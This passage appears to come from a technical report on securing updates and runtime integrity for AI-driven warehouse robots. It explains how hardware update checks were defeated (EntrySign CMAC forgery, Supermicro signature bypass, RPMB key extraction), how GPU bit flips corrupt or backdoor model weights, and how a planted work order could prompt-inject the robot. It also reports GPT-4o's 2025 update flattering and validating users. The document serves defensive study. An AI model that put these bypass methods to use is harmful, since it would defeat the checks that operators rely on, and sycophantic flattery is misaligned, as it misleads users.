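| SHE slot (guaranteed writes) | 100 | 100 seconds | 8.3 hours | 21 days |
| One flash block (round figure) | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 35 days | 5.7 years |
| 28-bit counter | 268 million | 8.5 years | 2,550 years | 153,000 years |
| 32-bit counter | 4.3 billion | 136 years | 40,800 years | 2.4 million years |

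Storage controllers can extend the life of flash by spreading rewrites over many blocks. This doesn't work for fuses, so a manufacturer should burn one only when an old version has become dangerous to run. Ordinary release numbers should be kept in rewritable storage. A SHE slot is poorly suited to anything that changes as often as Composer.

SHE's counter can skip values, so an authentic update that mistakenly contains the highest possible value would leave no higher value for later updates. The signing software should reject large jumps. RPMB's counter cannot skip values, so it doesn't have this problem.

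### Reviewers run out first

Suppose two people must each spend 30 minutes on every release. With one release every five minutes, that comes to:

288 releases × 2 reviewers × 0.5 hours = 288 reviewer-hours a day

The company would need 36 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, with 12 reviewing at any moment. By the time they had approved one release, six newer ones would be waiting. At Composer's fastest pace, the same rule requires 4.8 reviewer-hours a day, which a small team could manage if someone were available at night. Monthly releases would require one reviewer-hour a month.

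Half an hour is also very little time to judge a model, because reviewers have to read the test results and decide whether the tests covered the right things. Under pressure, they may start approving releases without reviewing them, and the gate would still accept their signatures.

**Delegated keys** let software sign on the reviewers' behalf. The company's main key could authorise an evaluation server to sign new weights for one model for 24 hours, but not changes to speed limits or permissions. The reviewers would then examine the tests and the server once a day instead of every release. But the server's key has to be online, and anyone who stole it could sign any weights for that model until it expired. The company could reduce this risk by copying Uptane's Director and restricting the online key to selecting among checkpoints that people had already approved. That would not help a system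 that produces a new checkpoint every few hours.

**Pre-approved ranges** suit numerical settings. The reviewers could sign a range once, such as 500 to 1,500 millimetres per second for the robot's speed limit. The site's software could then change the limit as often as needed within that range, and the gate would reject any value outside it. The range must have fixed endpoints, because a rule that let each change raise the limit by up to 10% would allow eight changes to take it from 1,500 to more than 3,200.

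The same problem makes ranges unsuitable for weights. A rule that no update may change more than 2% of the weights would have accepted every step that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, yet together those steps made the models noticeably better at mathematics. Steps of the same size could train a model to do something harmful.

### An emergency path that can only tighten limits

When a robot has nearly hit someone, the site manager can't wait for two reviewers. An emergency key could let one person lower the speed limit immediately, if the gate compared the new value with the current one and accepted only a decrease. Raising the limit again would require the normal approval. Someone who stole the emergency key could slow down or stop every robot in the fleet, which might be expensive, but could not make any of them faster.

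The gate needs a record of which direction is tighter for each setting. A lower maximum speed is tighter, but a lower minimum distance from people is looser. If a filter blocks any answer scoring above a threshold, a lower threshold is tighter because it blocks more answers. A tighter setting is not always safer. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit creates a new danger, so the manufacturer might set a minimum speed that lets the robot reach a safe place before it stops.

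Ordinary updates must not cancel an emergency limit by accident. Suppose the manager lowers the limit to 600, and an hour later the robot receives a routine release, signed the day before, that sets it to 1,500. The release is authentic and its version number is higher than the stored one, so the gate accepts it. The robot can avoid this by storing the emergency limit separately and obeying the lower of the two values. Only a signed message that names the emergency should remove the emergency limit.

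Policy files allow a similar rule if they are machine-readable. An emergency message could add a zone to the list of places the robot must not enter, but not remove one. This rule does not work for instructions written as ordinary text, because software cannot reliably tell whether a new sentence in a system prompt makes the model more cautious.

Weights have no order either, so an emergency key should not be able to install new ones. It could instead switch the robot to a simpler fallback model that reviewers had already approved. Rollback protection would normally reject an old model, so the manufacturer would have to authorise the fallback in advance for each release.

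## How have hardware update checks been defeated?

A hardware update check can use sound cryptography and still accept a change it should refuse. In each of the failures below, someone obtained a key, exploited a mistake in how the designers had applied the cryptography or written the code around it, or found that the check was not being enforced. Nobody broke AES or a signature scheme.

### A key that researchers could read from the chip

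RPMB's protection depends on the storage chip never revealing its key. Fukami, Buurke and Geradts (2024) showed in *Exploiting RPMB authentication in a closed source TEE implementation* that real chips can reveal it. The three, who work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, began the research after accidentally triggering the wipe routine on a Blackphone 2, a smartphone designed for privacy, while developing a way to guess its password.

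After 30 wrong passwords, the phone's TEE deletes the key that decrypts the user's data and raises an anti-rollback number stored in the RPMB partition. The file that held the deleted key has a MAC covering this number, so an older copy of the file no longer passes the check. This protection worked at first. When the researchers deliberately wiped a phone and restored its 29 GB of ordinary storage from a backup, the phone accepted the correct password but could not decrypt the data.

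They then found the RPMB key in plain text in the chip's flash memory. With the key, they restored the old anti-rollback number, and the phone started with its original data intact. They also extracted keys from a Samsung chip and a SanDisk chip. They add that some commercial products allow someone to delete the key and clear the write counter.

The write counter could have exposed the tampering, because it increased when the researchers changed the partition. But the phone kept no permanent copy of the counter for comparison and only read the current value from the chip. Fukami and colleagues suggest that the designers may have wanted to avoid locking owners out after ordinary data corruption. Even a stored copy would not have been enough, because an attacker with the key could install the key in a replacement chip and write to that chip until its counter reached the expected value.

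The same weakness in the warehouse robot would let a thief raise the speed limit. The thief could also lower the stored release number and reinstall the old policy file that allowed the robot into the loading dock. Either attack would require the robot and an engineer skilled enough to remove the chip. The Blackphone derives its RPMB key from a secret in its processor, so a key extracted from one phone does not work on others.

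The researchers recommend storing the key in fuses inside the chip's controller, where nobody can read it directly. They expect other measures, such as deriving the key from the storage chip's identification number, to add little security without this one. A manufacturer cannot add such fuses to chips it has already sold.

### A test key that manufacturers forgot to replace

In 2024, the firmware security company Binarly found that hundreds of products had a test key in place of the manufacturer's own Secure Boot platform key. The firmware supplier American Megatrends International (AMI) had generated the test key. Binarly's *BRLY-2024-005* says AMI probably supplied such keys to device makers as examples. Device makers often did not replace them, according to Binarly's *PKfail*, which gave the problem its name.

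Some Secure Boot platform keys had certificates containing the words "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly (2025) reports that the private half of one of these keys was in data that leaked in 2023. Anyone with that private key could authorise a new key exchange key and use it to change the lists of trusted and revoked software. Malicious software could then run before the operating system started, even with Secure Boot switched on.

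The signature check worked correctly on these computers. It verified that a holder of the platform key had approved a change, but the manufacturers had not made sure that only they held the key. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, advises owners to install updated firmware. It also hosts a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key.

A robot manufacturer that starts from a chip supplier's sample code could make the same mistake. It could catch the error on the production line by refusing to ship any robot whose stored public key also appears in the sample code.

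### EntrySign: a MAC in place of a hash function

Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a processor that determines how the processor carries out ordinary program instructions. AMD can fix some processor faults with microcode patches, and the processor should accept only patches that AMD has signed. To check this, it uses one digest to confirm that the public key supplied with the patch is AMD's and another to connect the signature to the patch's contents.

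Google's security team found a flaw, called EntrySign, in how AMD processors verify microcode signatures, and reported it to AMD in September 2024. According to the advisory reproduced on a security mailing list in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), the team could make the affected processors accept any patch it wrote.

AMD had computed the digests with CMAC, a message authentication code (MAC) built from AES. A hash function has to be collision-resistant, so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest even though everyone can compute it. A MAC is designed only to prevent people without the key from producing a valid tag, so its guarantee no longer applies once they know the key.

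CMAC encrypts a message one 16-byte block at a time and mixes each result into the next block. For a message of two blocks, m₁ and m₂, the calculation is essentially:

tag = E(K, E(K, m₁) ⊕ m₂)

CMAC also mixes a value derived from the key into the last block, but this value is the same for both messages and cancels out. Suppose a forger wants a different first block, m₁′. Anyone who knows K can calculate a second block that corrects the difference:

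m₂′ = m₂ ⊕ E(K, m₁) ⊕ E(K, m₁′)

The input to the last encryption is then the same as before, so the tag is too. In a toy version with small numbers, the "encryption" multiplies a number by 7, adds 3 and keeps the last two digits, and ordinary addition replaces ⊕.

| Step | Genuine message: 12, 40 | Forged message: 50, 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the first block | 84 + 3 = 87 | 350 + 3 = 353, so 53 |
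| Add the second block | 87 + 40 = 127, so 27 | 53 + 74 = 127, so 27 |
| Encrypt the sum | 189 + 3 = 192, so **92** | 189 + 3 = 192, so **92** |

The forger chose 50 freely and then worked out that 74 would give the right total. Someone who did not know the multiplier and the added number would have had to guess 87 and 53. AES can be part of a sound hash function, as in the Miyaguchi-Preneel construction that SHE uses to derive keys, but that construction does not rely on a secret.

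AMD's design therefore depended on keeping the CMAC key secret. Every processor needed the same key to compute the same digests for the same patch, so extracting it from one processor would have been enough to attack all the others that used it. According to the Google account that Solar Designer quotes, even extraction was unnecessary, because the key in an old Zen 1 processor was the example key printed in NIST's publication on CMAC, and AMD had reused it up to at least the Zen 4 generation.

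An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, outside any virtual machine, to use the flaw. Google's demonstration patch made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. It also marked each result as invalid so that correctly written software would ignore it.

The flaw matters most where the machine's administrator is the person the hardware is meant to keep out. AMD's SEV-SNP is a trusted execution environment (TEE) that protects a customer's virtual machine from the cloud company running it, and malicious microcode could break the virtual machine's secrecy and integrity. If a data-centre operator relied on such a TEE to hash model weights before loading them, an attacker could change how the processor runs the hashing program without changing the program itself.

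AMD replaced CMAC with a custom secure hash function. The AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the same chip, now updates the checking routine before the main processor cores can try to install a patch.

### The Supermicro update that described its own check

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that a compromised service processor, also called a baseboard management controller, can give an attacker hidden, lasting access to a whole fleet of servers. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the controller firmware they examined.

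Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits one of them, Alexander Tereshkin, with discovering a flaw in how the server maker checked new firmware for these controllers. Ivanov's *Broken Trust* (2025), written for Binarly, explains how the check works. The controller takes the public key from the firmware it is already running. It then reads a table in the uploaded file that lists the parts covered by the signature, hashes those parts and checks the signature against the result.

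The controller used a table in the uploaded file to find the data it had to check. It did so before verifying anything, because the designers assumed that they could trust the table. An attacker could therefore keep a complete copy of the genuine data somewhere in the file for the check to find, and put other code where the controller would run it. The signature would still be valid because it covered the genuine data and not the attacker's code.

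Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes:

- The first, announced in January 2025, restricted where the listed parts could be and which of them could count as signed. Binarly found a way around these rules. It also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, and disclosed both problems that September.
- The second added rules about the table's position, but on one product line removed the restrictions from the first fix. Binarly got around the new rules on both types of product.
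- The third, released in January 2026, fixed the parts' positions so that nobody could change the table or the important code without changing the digest. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reviewed the new code and concluded that it closed the hole.

The first two fixes blocked particular arrangements of the file but still let whoever wrote it decide what the controller checked. The manifests described earlier avoid this if the device first verifies the manifest's signature and then requires a matching digest for every part it will use.

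A second check at start-up could have limited the damage. Supermicro advertised a root of trust for one of the affected boards. But Ivanov found that it verified only the bootloader, which starts the controller's operating system, so the altered operating system ran unchecked.

Ivanov also identified two weaknesses that remained after the last fix. Supermicro had not changed its signing key, so older, vulnerable firmware still had valid signatures, although the new file-layout rules rejected it. On one board, the new checks ran in the controller's ordinary operating system, not in the TEE that performed the original check, so an intruder with full control of that operating system could bypass them.

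An attacker needs administrator access to the controller to use any of these flaws, and Supermicro knows of no malicious use. Its list of affected boards includes the G1SMH-G, which it sells in a server with NVIDIA's GH200 chip. Supermicro lists AI training and large language models among that server's main uses. Ivanov says the original flaw could give an attacker complete and lasting control of both the controller and the server's main operating system. Someone with that control could edit a model's system prompt or filter thresholds, unless a separate gate protected them.

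### Disturbing the comparison

An attacker with physical possession of a chip may be able to defeat its update check without knowing the key or finding a bug in the code. In fault injection, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip, for example by changing its supply voltage, so that it makes an error or skips an instruction. In an RPMB controller, a natural target is the comparison between the MAC it has calculated and the one in the request. If the disturbance makes the controller skip the instruction that rejects a mismatch, it writes the data even if the MAC is wrong, however long the key is.

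Chip designers can make this harder by repeating the comparison at unpredictable moments and by adding sensors that stop the chip when its voltage or clock is abnormal. Code that refuses by default, such as U-Boot's function for authenticating variables, also helps because skipping part of the check is then less likely to result in acceptance. With these measures an attacker needs more tries, but a thief who has taken a robot home can make thousands of attempts.

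### Triton: a switch left in the wrong position

Industrial plants have safety controllers that shut down equipment when conditions such as pressure become dangerous. Some of Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers have a physical key switch. Engineers can load new logic over the network when the switch is in its programming position, but the controller should refuse such changes when it is in the normal running position. The switch is meant to require someone at the plant to turn a key before anyone can reprogram the controller.

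In 2017, intruders reached Triconex controllers over the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and loaded malicious code, now known as Triton. Someone had left the key switch in the programming position. The attack was discovered after controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant.

The plant's staff had stopped using the switch as a barrier, so the intruders did not need to defeat it. The same could happen with the warehouse robot if technicians found it inconvenient to turn a key for every adjustment. Its designers could make the gate close automatically after one write or ten minutes. They could also prevent the robot from driving while the gate is open, which would give technicians a reason to turn the key back.

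### Comparing the remedies

**Separate keys for each device** limit the number of devices exposed when one key is extracted. They would not have fixed AMD's design, because processors with different CMAC keys would compute different digests for the same patch, so AMD would have had to sign each patch separately for every processor. A hash function without a secret key removes the problem. Devices can safely share a public verification key, but each manufacturer must generate its own key pair, as PKfail shows.

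**Independent review** would probably have helped most with EntrySign and the Supermicro flaws. A cryptographer reading AMD's design could have objected to its use of CMAC before anyone looked for the key. Binarly found the faults in Supermicro's first two fixes only after customers had received them, and Supermicro could have commissioned the same tests before release. Review is harder when the faulty part is inside a purchased chip. Fukami and colleagues had to X-ray the storage chip and monitor its internal connections to find where it kept the key, which few robot manufacturers could do for every component.

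Requiring **physical presence** blocks an attacker who has only network access, even one with a stolen signing key, if the gate needs both a signature and a switch turned by hand. It offers little protection against someone who has taken the device. It is also slow, since updating 1,000 robots takes 167 hours of work if a technician spends ten minutes at each. This could be acceptable for raising the maximum permitted speed or replacing the gate's own code, but not for weekly adapter updates.

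**Replaceable verification code** let AMD and Supermicro repair devices that customers already owned. It also gives attackers another target.

### Repairing a root of trust

Boot Guard, Intel's hardware check on start-up firmware, shows the risk of a root of trust that nobody can change or repair. The computer's manufacturer permanently records in the hardware a digest that identifies the keys to trust, and Binarly notes that the manufacturer cannot easily update it afterwards. If someone steals the corresponding private key, the computer will continue to trust the thief's signatures. A platform key is easier to replace, so owners of computers affected by PKfail could repair them.

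AMD could repair EntrySign because another component ran before the faulty check, but each machine needs a BIOS update from its manufacturer to receive the repair. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) lists corrected BIOS versions for dozens of boards and board families. In April 2026, more than 18 months after Google's report, Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) still described how the operating system would handle machines without the update.

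Those machines also cannot load AMD's newer microcode, because the old check cannot verify its signature format. AMD arranged for them to receive the last compatible microcode, from October 2025, so that they would not fall back to the much older version in their BIOS. They keep their existing protections, but unless the owner fixes the check, they miss later updates, including those unrelated to the original flaw.

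A robot manufacturer could reduce this problem by splitting the gate's code into two stages. The first, very small and unchangeable, would check one signature and one version number, then start the second. The second would read manifests, compare device identities and apply the rules for each setting. The manufacturer should be able to replace the second stage, because the Supermicro flaws were in complicated code like this.

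Fuses could hold the version number, because the second stage should rarely change. A chip with 64 fuses would allow more than four replacements a year over the robot's 15-year life.

A mistake in the first stage would still be permanent. The manufacturer can prepare for some of these mistakes by building in two public keys for different signature schemes and a fuse that disables either one. If someone steals one private key or finds a weakness in its scheme, the manufacturer can disable that key and continue with the other. But an attacker must not be able to use the fuse to disable both keys, which would block all future repairs.

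Owners also need to know which machines have been repaired. AMD's attestation reports include the security firmware version, so a customer can confirm the EntrySign fix from inside a virtual machine before sending it confidential data. A company with 1,000 robots could collect similar reports and keep unrepaired robots at low speed or away from areas where people work. A software update cannot fix a readable key in the storage chip, so a company with that flaw has to replace the chip or prevent strangers from getting hold of the robot.

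## Does an authenticated write guarantee what the model does at run time?

Even if the write gate works perfectly and the robot's storage contains exactly the weights the manufacturer signed, the robot can still run different weights, because its computer copies them several times before using them. With the right weights, the model's behaviour still depends on text, images and sensor readings that nobody signed.

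### From storage to the motors

In a robot with a separate GPU, the weights start in ordinary storage, and the check at loading catches any change made there. The loader copies them into the main processor's memory, where an intruder who controls the operating system can change the copy unless a TEE isolates it.

The weights then cross the PCIe connection into GPU memory. Spoczynski and Melara warn that someone with access to the connection or the GPU memory could alter the weights after the main processor has checked them. The threats they list include software bugs that corrupt GPU memory and malicious peripherals with direct memory access, which lets a device reach memory without involving the main processor.

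Some differences are harmless. Inference software often rearranges weights or rounds them to a smaller format to make the model run faster, so the copy in GPU memory no longer matches the signed digest. To check this copy later, the robot needs a second digest. The manufacturer can sign one in advance if the conversion always gives the same result. Otherwise, the loader can compute one immediately after the conversion and keep it in protected memory.

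The inference software turns the model's output into a command, which the main processor passes to the motor controller. An intruder who replaced that software could ignore the model and send any command, even though the weights in GPU memory stayed correct.

### The gap between checking and use

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which data pass a check and then change before the system has finished using them. Suppose the main processor checks the robot's weights at 6:00, the GPU has its copy ten seconds later, and the robot works until 22:00. An intruder has ten seconds to alter the weights before the model starts and another 16 hours while it runs.

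If the GPU hashes the weights after they arrive in its own memory, the first ten seconds no longer matter. Spoczynski and Melara present their GPU-based design as eliminating the gap, but a single check still leaves the 16 hours uncovered. They also propose repeated checks during operation and warn against reusing a stored result, because someone may have changed the weights since the check.

### Changing weights without writing to them

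Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows leak charge until a bit flips. The program accesses only memory it has permission to use, so ordinary access controls do not stop it.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair memory errors, was off, as it is by default. The researchers tested four of the card's memory banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip. The same tests flipped no bits on an A100 data-centre GPU or an RTX 3080 laptop GPU.

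They then attacked five image classifiers whose owner shared the A6000 with the attacker, each using the GPU in turn. A single flipped bit had these effects on the share of images that each model classified correctly:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |
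| Average | 71.26% | 0.08% |

The models had to choose among 1,000 categories, so guessing would have scored 0.10%. Each result is the worst of 50 attempts, which took about half an hour per model. The faulty bit stayed in the same physical place, and the researchers moved the model in memory between attempts so that the bit fell in a different weight. On average, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

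The damage depends on which part of the number changes. The models used a 16-bit format in which a typical weight is:

weight = ± 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + m/1024)

Here e is a five-bit exponent and m is a ten-bit fraction. For a weight of 0.01, e is 8, or 01000 in binary. Flipping its first bit gives 11000, or 24, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ and turns 0.01 into about 655. Two of the four flips the researchers tried changed this bit. The other two changed bits in the fraction. Those flips could change a weight by at most about 6%, and they lowered average accuracy by no more than 0.02 percentage points.

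In bfloat16, the other common 16-bit format, the first exponent bit is in the same position, and flipping it would multiply a small weight by 2¹²⁸.

A robot whose model could only guess would be dangerous, but its operators would probably notice quickly. A change that removes only one safety behaviour would be harder to spot. Earlier researchers have used bit flips to put hidden backdoors in models, and the 2025 paper *PrisonBreak* describes jailbreaking language models, or getting them to ignore their safety rules, with at most 25 targeted flips. GPUHammer did not show that precision. Its attacker had eight usable bits and moved the model around in memory at random.

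### Error correction and the 2026 attacks

NVIDIA responded by urging customers to switch on ECC, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Lin and colleagues found that ECC on the A6000 took up 6.5% of memory, cut memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed AI applications by 3% to 10%. Those losses are modest, and ECC would have corrected every bit flip in their experiment.

For each 16 bytes of data, the A6000's ECC appears to correct one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error somewhere else, and the circuit then changes a bit that was correct.

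In 2026, three independent teams extended the attacks beyond AI models. They used bit flips in GPU memory to read and write the main processor's memory, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*. ECC still stopped those attacks.

Lin, Qu and colleagues then defeated ECC in *GPUThor* (2026). They tested four NVIDIA workstation cards, including the A6000. With ECC off, they caused 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 experiment. At that density, several flips sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes, and they counted 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards.

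The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards offered no way to turn it on. The attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each of these forces a GPU reset, so an attacker can at least keep the card out of service. But the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after it detects the error, and programs can use the corrupted data in the meantime. ECC's failed repairs also made the corruption worse, leaving between 2 and 13 wrong bits each time. In one case, three bits flipped and ECC treated them as a single error, flipping a fourth bit while the program kept running.

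Either kind of error gave them full administrator rights on the computer. An intruder with those rights can change the robot's system prompt and inference software. The intruder can also send requests to the write gate, but the gate will still reject any without a valid signature.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates NVIDIA's new security notice to 21 August and expects the attack code to become public on 15 November. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computers for research, relayed the notice's main advice that ECC is not a complete defence and that owners should combine it with an IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of main memory the GPU can reach. Owners should also monitor memory errors and review who shares a GPU. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to administrator rights.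 The researchers demonstrated the route based on uncorrectable errors only on systems with the IOMMU off, but the route based on the silent triple flip worked with it on.

The risk to the data-centre model depends on its memory. Its GPUs probably use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Neither experiment produced a flip in HBM, although the error correction built into the A100's HBM may have hidden single flips. Giving each customer a whole GPU, or a separate section of its memory, also prevents the 2025 attack on another customer's model. Neither team tested the case of a small robot whose main processor and GPU share one memory. Earlier researchers flipped bits in such a memory from the built-in graphics processor of a mobile device, using an older generation of chips.

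### How late each method detects a change

Designers can choose among several ways to catch a change after loading, or combine them.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | One or two flipped bits in 16 bytes | Some triple flips, and anything that software writes | Next read, plus about 10 milliseconds on the A6000 |
| Encrypted memory without MACs | Nothing | All changes | Never |
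| Encrypted memory with MACs | Flips, and writes from outside the protected environment | Writes by software inside it | Next read |
| Re-hashing every 30 seconds | Any change still present during the check | Changes that an intruder reverses in time | Up to 30 seconds, plus hashing time |
| Attestation | Wrong software or weights at loading | Later changes in memory | Until someone reads the report |

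Encrypting memory with a MAC on each piece catches tampering earliest, because the hardware can reject altered data before the model uses them. This needs extra memory and bandwidth, a problem Naskar left to future work in his design for robot-sized computers. Intel's TDX already checks memory integrity for virtual machines, according to Spoczynski and Melara, but its extension to GPUs is still planned.

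Re-hashing is easier to add to existing machines. Spoczynski and Melara give a sample command that checks a running model every 30 seconds. If the robot's GPU can hash 14 GB in 0.16 seconds, these checks take about 0.5% of the GPU's time. But a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 45 metres between checks. An intruder who knows the schedule can also alter the weights just after one check and restore them before the next. Random timing makes this riskier, but it would still catch a three-second change only about one time in ten.

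Re-hashing works only for data that should stay constant. The model's intermediate results change at every step, so there is no correct digest to compare them with. The hashing program also needs the same isolation at run time as it does at loading.

A newly signed attestation report can contain an old measurement. A TPM records the digest of the weights when the robot loads them, and a later change in memory does not alter that record. If the robot loads its weights at 6:00 and the manufacturer requests a report at noon, the TPM signs the 6:00 measurement together with the nonce sent at noon. The nonce proves only that the signature is new. A robot that re-hashes its weights after loading could include the latest result in each report, so that the manufacturer also learns their more recent state.

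### Inputs that nobody signed

All these methods look for changes to stored data, but a model can also start behaving differently when its weights and settings are exactly as the manufacturer approved them.

A language model receives its system prompt, user messages, retrieved documents and tool results as one sequence of tokens. Any part can influence the output, and the hardware doesn't control how much. Suppose the robot's signed policy file prohibits entering the loading dock. Someone then adds to the warehouse database a work order claiming that the dock is closed to people today and robots may use it. Adding the work order requires access to the database but not a signing key. If the model follows the work order instead of the policy, the robot drives into the dock even though every digest still matches.

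The Raspberry Pi experiment used prompt injection, which means planting text to redirect a model. The planted passages did not change the model's weights. They carried a valid signature, but unsigned passages would have had the same effect.

Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction containing no explicitly harmful language may still lead to a hazardous movement, so a filter that judges only the text can miss the danger. They also describe attacks that don't need text. False signals fed to a robot's laser scanner can stop it from detecting obstacles, and false signals fed to its satellite navigation can give it the wrong position.

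Conversation memory makes such effects last, because some AI agents save notes from one session and read them in the next. If the robot saves the false claim about the dock, the claim could affect its behavior for weeks, much as an altered setting would. Reviewers could not approve every note in advance, but the robot could record the source of each note and sign the record. Engineers could then find and delete every note that came from a compromised database, though the record would not show them whether a note was true.

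### What attestation of an AI agent would prove

An AI agent's software can keep a signed log of its actions, but the log is only as reliable as that software. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a log to an aircraft crew's own logbook and proposes adding a hardware report, which would act like a sealed flight recorder.

In his design, the agent's software computes a digest of the recorded outcome and combines it with a nonce from the party checking the log. The TPM signs the result together with its measurements, which include the model's digest. In Sokolov's four test cases, the checker accepted a genuine report, flagged one with a different model digest, and rejected both a replayed old report and a forged outcome attached to a genuine report. He used a software imitation of a TPM and a stand-in for the model's digest, so the test shows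 that the protocol works but not that any hardware would protect it.

On a real TPM, this would prove that a machine that had loaded known software and weights had recently requested a signature for a particular outcome. Sokolov notes that it would not prove that anyone had authorised the action, which the log has to show separately. The report would still be genuine if the false work order had sent the robot into the loading dock. An investigator may not be able to check the report by repeating the run, because many models choose their words partly at random. Anyone relying on the report also has to trust the hardware vendor and the party that checks the measurements.

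The design also depends on the measured software to submit the true outcome. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a proof of execution, which the hardware issues only if a particular program has run to completion without interference. The proof covers both the program and its output. The protected program reads the camera directly, so malware in the operating system cannot substitute another picture.

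Their prototype added only 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time of an image classifier on a small microcontroller, a much smaller workload than a 7-billion-parameter model on a GPU. The researchers exclude physical attacks and fault injection. The proof does not guarantee a correct result if the inference program has a bug, and it cannot show that the scene in front of the camera was genuine.

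### Limits inside and outside the model

A speed limit in the motor controller does not depend on knowing why the model asked for a particular speed. The controller compares each request with the stored limit and uses the smaller number:

motor speed = min(requested speed, 1,200)

If the model requests 3,000 millimetres per second, perhaps because of a false work order, a flipped bit in the GPU or a fault in training, the robot moves at its limit of 1,200. If the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the limit keeps its stopping distance to 0.36 metres, compared with 2.25 metres at the requested speed.

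This works only if every command to the motors, including commands to reverse, goes through the controller. The controller's own program needs protection, and the controller must get the limit through an authenticated read. It must also measure the wheels' speed itself, since an intruder who controls the main processor could report a false speed.

The manufacturer could instead put the limit in a signed system prompt: "Never move faster than 1.2 metres per second." The signature protects the sentence from alteration, and a well-designed loader can ensure that the model receives it. But the model processes the sentence along with the rest of its input and may still request 3,000, and no part of the machine checks that request against the sentence.

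The same distinction applies to other safety settings. A list of permitted tools is an outside limit if a separate program checks it before any tool runs, but only advice if it just appears in the prompt. A filter threshold is partly enforced. The software reliably blocks any answer that scores above it, but the score often comes from another model, which an attacker may be able to fool. A motion controller that tracks the robot's position can enforce forbidden zones, but false navigation signals could defeat it.

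Limits enforced outside the model also cover only what a simple device can measure. The motor controller can hold the robot to 1.2 metres per second, but it cannot detect whether the robot is carrying the right pallet or blocking a fire exit. For rules like these, the manufacturer still depends on the model's judgement, or on a more complicated checker that has to recognise what the robot is doing.

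## Who should be able to sign, and what does a valid signature leave unproved?

A valid signature on the robot's new policy file shows where the file came from and that it hasn't been altered since it was signed, but whether its rules are safe depends on what the signers checked before signing. Two well-documented updates, one to security software and one to a language model, did harm even though each came from the right company through the right channel.

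### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs partly in the core of Windows. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules that crashed customers' computers. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were caught in reboot loops.

The rules arrived in a "channel file", which CrowdStrike can replace without changing the Falcon program. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), Falcon downloads channel files only from a server with a specific certificate. It compares each file's SHA-256 digest with one from the same server, and checks the digest again before loading the file. The July file passed these checks because it was genuine. The company describes no separate signature on each file, but the checks serve the same purpose.

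CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 input fields when Falcon supplied only 20 inputs. Nobody noticed because every earlier rule of this type, including those used in testing, accepted any value in the 21st field. When one of the new rules required a particular value there, Falcon tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's validation program had checked the new rules, but it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

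CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of inputs. It now tests every new rule before release, releases rules in stages, and lets customers choose where and when to install them. The company stresses that the file contained configuration data and no code. The robot's settings are also configuration data, so they need to be tested as carefully as its firmware.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

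On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

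Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to launch. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. It edited the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add tests for flattery and announce even small updates.

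A write gate would have accepted this update. It could also have delayed the recovery, because rollback protection would have required someone to sign the old version again as a new release. The people who can sign therefore have to be reachable outside working hours, including on a Sunday night.

### A separate key for each kind of change

If one key can authorise every change, a thief or careless employee who has it can change anything. The robot manufacturer could divide signing authority as follows, much as Uptane does among its roles for vehicles.

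| Key | What it can change | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Speed limit, within an approved range | Site managers |
| Policy | Forbidden zones and instructions | Safety engineers |
| Weights | The model and its adapters | The model team and a separate test team |
| Root | The list of keys and the approved ranges | Five people, with keys kept offline |

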